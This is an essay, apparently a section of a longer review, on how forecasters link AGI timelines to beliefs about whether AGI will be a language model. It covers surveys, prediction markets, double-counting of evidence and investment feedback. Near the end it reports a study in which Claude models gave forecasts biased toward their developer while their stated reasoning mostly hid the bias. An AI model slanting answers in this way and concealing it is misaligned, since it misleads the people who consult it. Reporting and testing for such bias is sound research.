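The objection about continual learning is probably the hardest to answer with existing tests. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn the rules of a game as it plays, not just recall what it learned in training. But it can do this by keeping a record of the game in its context window, and the test doesn't measure whether it could build up skill over months in a new job. Benson-Tilsen argues that even a language model that never stopped training would be slow to form new concepts, because it would still be learning in the same way.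 Byrnes has a similar objection to learning by imitation.

A fair test would put a language model and a capable newcomer in the same unfamiliar job for several months, with no help from the model's developers, and compare how much each improved. If the model improved as much as the newcomer, even Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen would have a strong reason to expect AGI sooner. The implications for architecture would depend on how the developers had enabled the model to learn on the job. A system that relied on stored notes and regular retraining would still be LLM-like, while one that used a new learning rule could be the first example of a new paradigm.

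## What forecasters say, and how the two beliefs reinforce each other

No one seems to have counted how many people hold each combination of the two beliefs. Researchers usually survey people about dates and occasionally about architecture, but they survey different people at different times. Sarma and colleagues come closest to an overview, dividing expert opinion into three groups and giving the second group two ranges of dates.

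| Group | View of the technology | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current designs are enough, with more computing power, small improvements and AI-assisted research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling still helps, but AGI needs some new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
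| Economic skeptics | Progress may be fast, but adoption will be slow | 2040s or later, for effects on the economy |

The first three dates get later as the groups expect a bigger departure from current systems, which is the usual association. But the table is not evidence that the association holds, because Sarma and colleagues did not count how many people hold each view. They call the groups "ideal types" and say that individual experts may hold mixed views. The table also has no row for people who expect a new paradigm within a few years.

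The first two groups differ only slightly. Scaling maximalists also expect better algorithms, but consider them minor compared with more computing power, while paradigm shift advocates consider them essential. Two people could therefore expect the same system in 2034 and still belong to different groups.

### Expert surveys

In the best-known survey result on architecture, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence [AAAI], 2025).

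The survey had 475 respondents, 67 percent from academia and 19 percent from companies. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI, and 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 percent represents about 110 to 130 people. AAAI warns that the respondents on embodied AI were self-selected, and 74 percent of them considered the topic at least somewhat relevant to their own research.

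The news site The Decoder headlined its article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Replacing "current AI approaches" with "language models" does little harm, because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches would be enough must also doubt that scaling just one of them, language models, would be. Leaving out "scaling up" matters more, because a researcher who expects AGI to be a language model with some new form of memory could truthfully have answered "very unlikely".

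The report's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Some respondents may therefore not have counted large-scale reinforcement learning as a current approach. The question also had no date, so the 76 percent could include people who expect a new paradigm by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about dates. Every month it gives a new set of questions to a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as to a group of superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, notes that little earlier work had systematically mapped what these groups believe about AI.

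*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer results from the institute, based on a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

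The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we multiply each chance by 0.8, we get about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall median is then in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

On average, the same experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to agriculture's, a threshold close to the usual definition of transformative AI. They seem to consider an impact that large more likely by then than AGI, though the 35 percent is an average and the other figures are medians.

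In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. These answers are already somewhat out of date, because Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. In their written explanations, most forecasters who gave high probabilities expected incremental improvements over the language models of the time to be enough. This is one of the few signs from a survey that forecasters who expect faster progress also have more confidence in language models, though the question was about mathematics, not AGI.

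### Forecasting sites on architecture

Metaculus, which collects forecasts from its users, and Manifold, where users bet play money, have both had questions about the architecture of the first AGI. The broadest is Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Around October 2024, its 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95 percent and a mean of 84.8 percent, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. If three-quarters of them had answered exactly 95 percent, the rest would have averaged about 54 percent.

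Traders are much less sure about transformers. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51 percent. A system counts if it combines information from different parts of the input mainly through attention, the mechanism that defines the transformer. The market cancels all bets if there is no AGI by 2049, so the 51 percent is conditional on AGI arriving by that distant date. The question also differs slightly from whether the first AGI will be a language model, since a transformer that learned everything by trial and error would count but a language model built on Mamba would not.

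A second market offered four answers. In May 2026, Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* gave these probabilities:

| What AGI will need | Probability |
|---|---|
| Transformers alone | 7% |
| Transformers plus breakthroughs that build on them | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model, such as Mamba | 5% |
| A paradigm shift | 38% |

Only about nine people had traded, so the exact numbers mean little. But they show how a low probability for pure scaling can be consistent with a much higher one for its close descendants. The AAAI result and the 51 percent for transformers are compatible for the same reason.

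In Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), 65 forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that transformers or designs derived from them would still lead in language modeling in December 2025. This forecast doesn't cover whether language models will become AGI.

Metaculus users have also forecast the date of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than most. The 2033 date and the 95 percent for deep learning come from different questions, which different people may have answered. Even if the same people answered both, we wouldn't know whether the ones with early dates were the ones confident in deep learning.

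### A question that would ask for both

None of these surveys and markets asks the same people for a date and an architecture together. The closest are Manifold's conditional market and the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, which also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Greenblatt's 65 percent for language models if AGI comes before 2035 is the right kind of answer, but it comes from one person. A survey could ask:

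> Consider the first AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Divide 100 points among 13 outcomes according to how likely you think each one is. Twelve of the outcomes combine an arrival period with a type of system. The periods are (1) by the end of 2030, (2) 2031 to 2035, (3) 2036 to 2050, and (4) after 2050. The types are (a) a system first trained mainly to predict text, then improved with training methods already in use in 2026; (b) a system first trained mainly to predict text, but with a new basic learning method added later; and (c) any other system. The 13th outcome is that no such system ever arrives.

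The points for a single period show which kind of system the respondent expects if AGI arrives then, and the points for a single kind show when the respondent expects AGI if that kind comes first. Respondents wouldn't need to know any formula. They should fill in a second set of points for the system that first automates AI research, since many people expect that system to be a language model even if AGI isn't.

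Asking the same people every six months would show which outcomes gained points after a major result. It would also help to ask half of them for their overall date first and the other half for their overall view of architecture first. If the order changed the answers, the two beliefs would be influencing each other without new evidence.

### One result, counted twice

A new result can justify changing both beliefs. But a forecaster counts the result twice if they use it to raise the probability that transformative AI will be a language model, move the expected date earlier as a consequence, and then treat the earlier date as a further reason to expect a language model.

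In the first example, transformative AI is a language model in 50 of the 100 futures and something else in the other 50. It arrives by 2030 in 35 of the 100. Suppose a new model does surprisingly well at research. The forecaster thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening if transformative AI is a language model that arrives by 2030, 40 percent if it is a language model that arrives from 2031 to 2035, and 20 percent otherwise.

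| | Probability of a language model | Chance of arrival by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50% | 35% |
| Result counted once | 71% | 56% |
| Result counted twice | 86% | 74% |

The second row is correct. To get it, the forecaster multiplies the number of futures in each group by the chance of seeing the result in that group, then divides by the new total. This updates both beliefs at once, so no further adjustment is needed. The third row shows what happens if the forecaster multiplies again because the shorter timeline seems like new evidence.

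The forecasting literature makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once, though there is no direct evidence of how often people do this. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. They also report that markets often move quickly after a major model release, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. If one impressive model moves a survey, a market and a trend line, a reader who treats them as three pieces of evidence counts that model three times. A forecaster can avoid this by listing the underlying results instead of the forecasts and counting each result once.

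### One belief changes and the other doesn't

The opposite mistake is to update one belief but not the other. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that AGI will be a scaled-up language model and, using the first example's numbers, a 50 percent chance that it will arrive by 2030. After some disappointing results, they lower the first figure to 50 percent but leave the second unchanged, though it should fall to 35 percent. If someone later asks why they still lean toward language models, they may answer that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and nothing else could be ready so soon. That answer is circular, because the 2030 estimate was based on their earlier confidence in language models.

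Skeptics can make the same mistake. Someone who expected AGI to arrive late because language models couldn't plan might accept that the models now can, but keep the late date and argue that today's methods will be obsolete by then.

This is a plausible error, but nobody appears to have measured it. Measuring it would require asking the same people about both beliefs at least twice. People can avoid the error by writing down in advance what each belief depends on, so that when they change one belief they can check whether the other should change too. Ruthenis, for example, wrote that his other predictions might be invalid if longer reasoning solved mathematics.

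### Investment that follows forecasts

The evidence that forecasts and events affect each other is stronger for investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI often predict the earliest dates. Their forecasts justify the spending, and other people take the spending as a sign that the forecasts are right. The companies may also spend because they fear falling behind a competitor, or because few other investments look as good.

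Yet the same review rates capital investment as a highly robust signal, in a table meant to show how consistent and independent each signal is. Spending is consistent, but the circularity that Sarma and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that it is independent.

The strongest argument for treating the investment in AI as evidence is its scale. The most ambitious project of the expert-system boom of the 1980s, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The largest technology companies now spend more than 600 times that on AI infrastructure every year. An investor risking that much has a reason to get the forecast right. But the companies may all be relying on the same trend lines, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond those trends.

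A forecast can also help make itself true. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips improved, and the semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to that pace. If forecasts of early AGI lead investors to fund larger language models, language models may reach AGI sooner and ahead of the alternatives. Pessimistic forecasts can likewise reduce investment and delay AGI.

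A forecaster has to consider AI spending separately as a cause of progress and as evidence that AGI is close. The spending's effect on progress belongs in the estimate of how fast language models will improve, and most forecasting models based on computing power already include it there. Its value as evidence depends on how likely companies would be to spend this much if AGI weren't close. Suppose the chance of such spending is 90 percent if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 60 percent if it won't, since fear of competitors would produce much of it anyway. A forecaster who starts with a 35 percent chance of AGI by 2030 should then move to 45 percent. If investors are only reacting to results the forecaster has already counted, the estimate shouldn't move at all.

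### The last conversation

Demski's median date for superintelligence depends on whom he talked to last. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he says that talking to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat moves it later, while talking to Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau moves it earlier. He took part in the debate partly to see whether he could defend his current view or would change it again.

Conversations like these can change both beliefs at once, because the other person usually offers a whole picture of the future. Demski says that AI 2027 strengthened his short timelines by arguing that language models needn't improve at everything, as long as they keep improving at the abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion. A reader who accepts that argument will probably expect transformative AI sooner and be more confident that it will come from language models. Changing both beliefs is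 reasonable if the argument is good, but not if they change back after the next conversation.

One person's account can't show how common this is, and other evidence suggests that many forecasters are harder to sway. Sarma and colleagues mention a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 74 percent of participants who answered the same question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart, changed their answer by at most one point on a ten-point scale. One point can still be a large change, though, such as from rating AI as important as electricity to rating it as important as agriculture.

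Someone in Demski's position could write down an estimate after each conversation and average them. If arrival by 2030 seems 60 percent likely after one conversation and 10 percent likely after another, and the arguments are equally good, 35 percent is a better estimate than either. They could then change that estimate only when they hear a new argument or fact.

Forecasters may also have discussed these questions with a chatbot. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave language models a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company, then asked for the probability that any company would achieve AGI using language models. The tagged company shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude models' answers were biased toward Anthropic, their developer, and their written reasoning mostly didn't disclose this. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had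 a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues caution that they developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results aren't a fair ranking, and that many of the biases they found were small.

Even a small bias matters if many forecasters consult the same few models. Sarma and colleagues used language models to write most of the first draft of their review. They checked the draft themselves and found no systematic slant in its errors, but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. A forecaster can test for bias as Betley and colleagues did, by asking the question several times with different company names and seeing whether the answer changes.

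### What counts as a language model

Both beliefs can also grow stronger because the meaning of "LLM" expands. Genewein and colleagues define the current paradigm as the standard recipe of pretraining and fine-tuning a transformer. But they count a research topic as an evolution of that paradigm if it has "a very large and active research community" working on leading models, and they think AGI will need some of these evolutions.

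This is a sensible way to describe a research field, but it causes problems in a forecast. Promising methods attract researchers, so a new way of learning could first count as a new paradigm, then as an evolution of the current one once enough people worked on it. It would almost certainly be popular by the time it produced AGI, so the AGI would count as a product of the current paradigm almost regardless of how it learned.

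Manifold's transformer market has a similar weakness. If nobody can tell from public information whether the first AGI is a transformer, the market resolves according to how the AGI's developers describe it. A company with a successful line of transformers could keep the name for commercial reasons, while a start-up might call a small variation on the transformer a new architecture.

Relabeling can also shorten a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that transformative AI will be a language model, with a 60 percent chance of arrival by 2030 if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. The overall chance of arrival by 2030 is then 35 percent. Suppose also that hybrid systems make up 20 percentage points of the half that isn't language models. If the forecaster starts calling hybrids language models, the probability of a language model rises to 70 percent. Applying the 60 percent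 to the whole enlarged category would then raise the overall chance of arrival by 2030 to 45 percent, though nothing about the world has changed. The correct figure for the enlarged category is about 46 percent, which keeps the overall chance at 35 percent.

Skeptics can change the definition too, by deciding that whatever succeeds was never really a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues' new name for o1 had that effect, whether or not they had good technical reasons for it. Either side can avoid this by settling on a definition when they make the forecast and giving probabilities for more than one version of it. On Manifold's four-way market, the probability is 7 percent for transformers alone and 57 percent for transformers with breakthroughs added, so the choice of definition affects the forecast more than almost any new result could.

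### Planning for an early arrival

People who try to reduce the risks of AI have to choose which future to prepare for. Those who prepare for transformative AI to arrive soon will mostly work on language models, because those are the systems likely to be in use then and the ones available for experiments. After a few years, their skills, colleagues and plans all fit a future in which language models soon become transformative, and they may find it harder to see that future as only one possibility.

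Benson-Tilsen complains in the debate that people working on existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little on plans that help if it takes longer. He says this is why he argues that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely. In 2023, Byrnes suspected that he was the only person in the field who favored a brain-like design, which also suggests that the field emphasizes short-timeline plans.

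Neither presents a count. An imbalance in the field also wouldn't prove that planning changes beliefs, because people who already expect language models to become transformative soon have more reason to take these jobs. It might also be best to work on the case where transformative AI arrives early, even if that is unlikely, because the work might have more effect in that case.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that last possibility. It compares how much good a person could do, which it calls leverage, if AI research became fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is.

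The usual argument for focusing on early dates is that fewer people are prepared for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought gives several reasons to focus on later dates. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and another eight years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. Researchers would also understand the problem better. But governments and others would have had time to act too, so there might be less left for any one group to do.

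Forethought calculates the value of reducing takeover risk as

reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

Two of its researchers estimated the second term by multiplying the chances of avoiding various other disasters, such as a small group seizing power. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ widely, but the ratios of the 2035 value to the 2027 value are closer, at about 1.3 and 1.5. A reduction in takeover risk would therefore have to be 30 to 50 percent larger in the 2027 case to do as much good as in the 2035 case.

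Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would meet that condition, but thinks funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, when they would have more time to spend money well. People trying to improve the future in other ways probably have the most leverage if AI research isn't automated for more than ten years. Forethought isn't confident in these numbers, and its researchers say they could easily have favored a different date if they had made the estimates on another day.

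Forethought also says that superintelligence is especially likely to come from the current paradigm if it arrives early, and suggests that this paradigm may be unusually safe because its models learn so much about human values from text. This would somewhat reduce the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives early, though Forethought still thinks the overall risk is probably lower if it arrives later. The argument is weaker for anyone who believes a new paradigm could arrive by 2027.

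A person choosing a project should multiply leverage by probability. Suppose someone gives the 2027 case 10 percent and the 2035 case 30 percent. With Forethought's ratios, they should work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce takeover risk about four to five times as much there as in the 2035 case. A researcher who meets that condition can spend a career preparing for a case they consider only 10 percent likely. Similarly, as Sarma and colleagues point out, military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan even if they think it unlikely.

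There is no direct evidence that people who plan this way come to overestimate the chance of an early arrival. The best evidence would come from people who recorded their forecasts and then moved to language-model research for unrelated reasons, such as a job offer. If their forecast dates shifted earlier by more than those of similar people who didn't move, and both groups had seen the same results, the work itself might have caused the difference. Until someone collects such data, researchers can write down their probabilities before choosing a project, and ask people with no stake in that project to make the same forecast.
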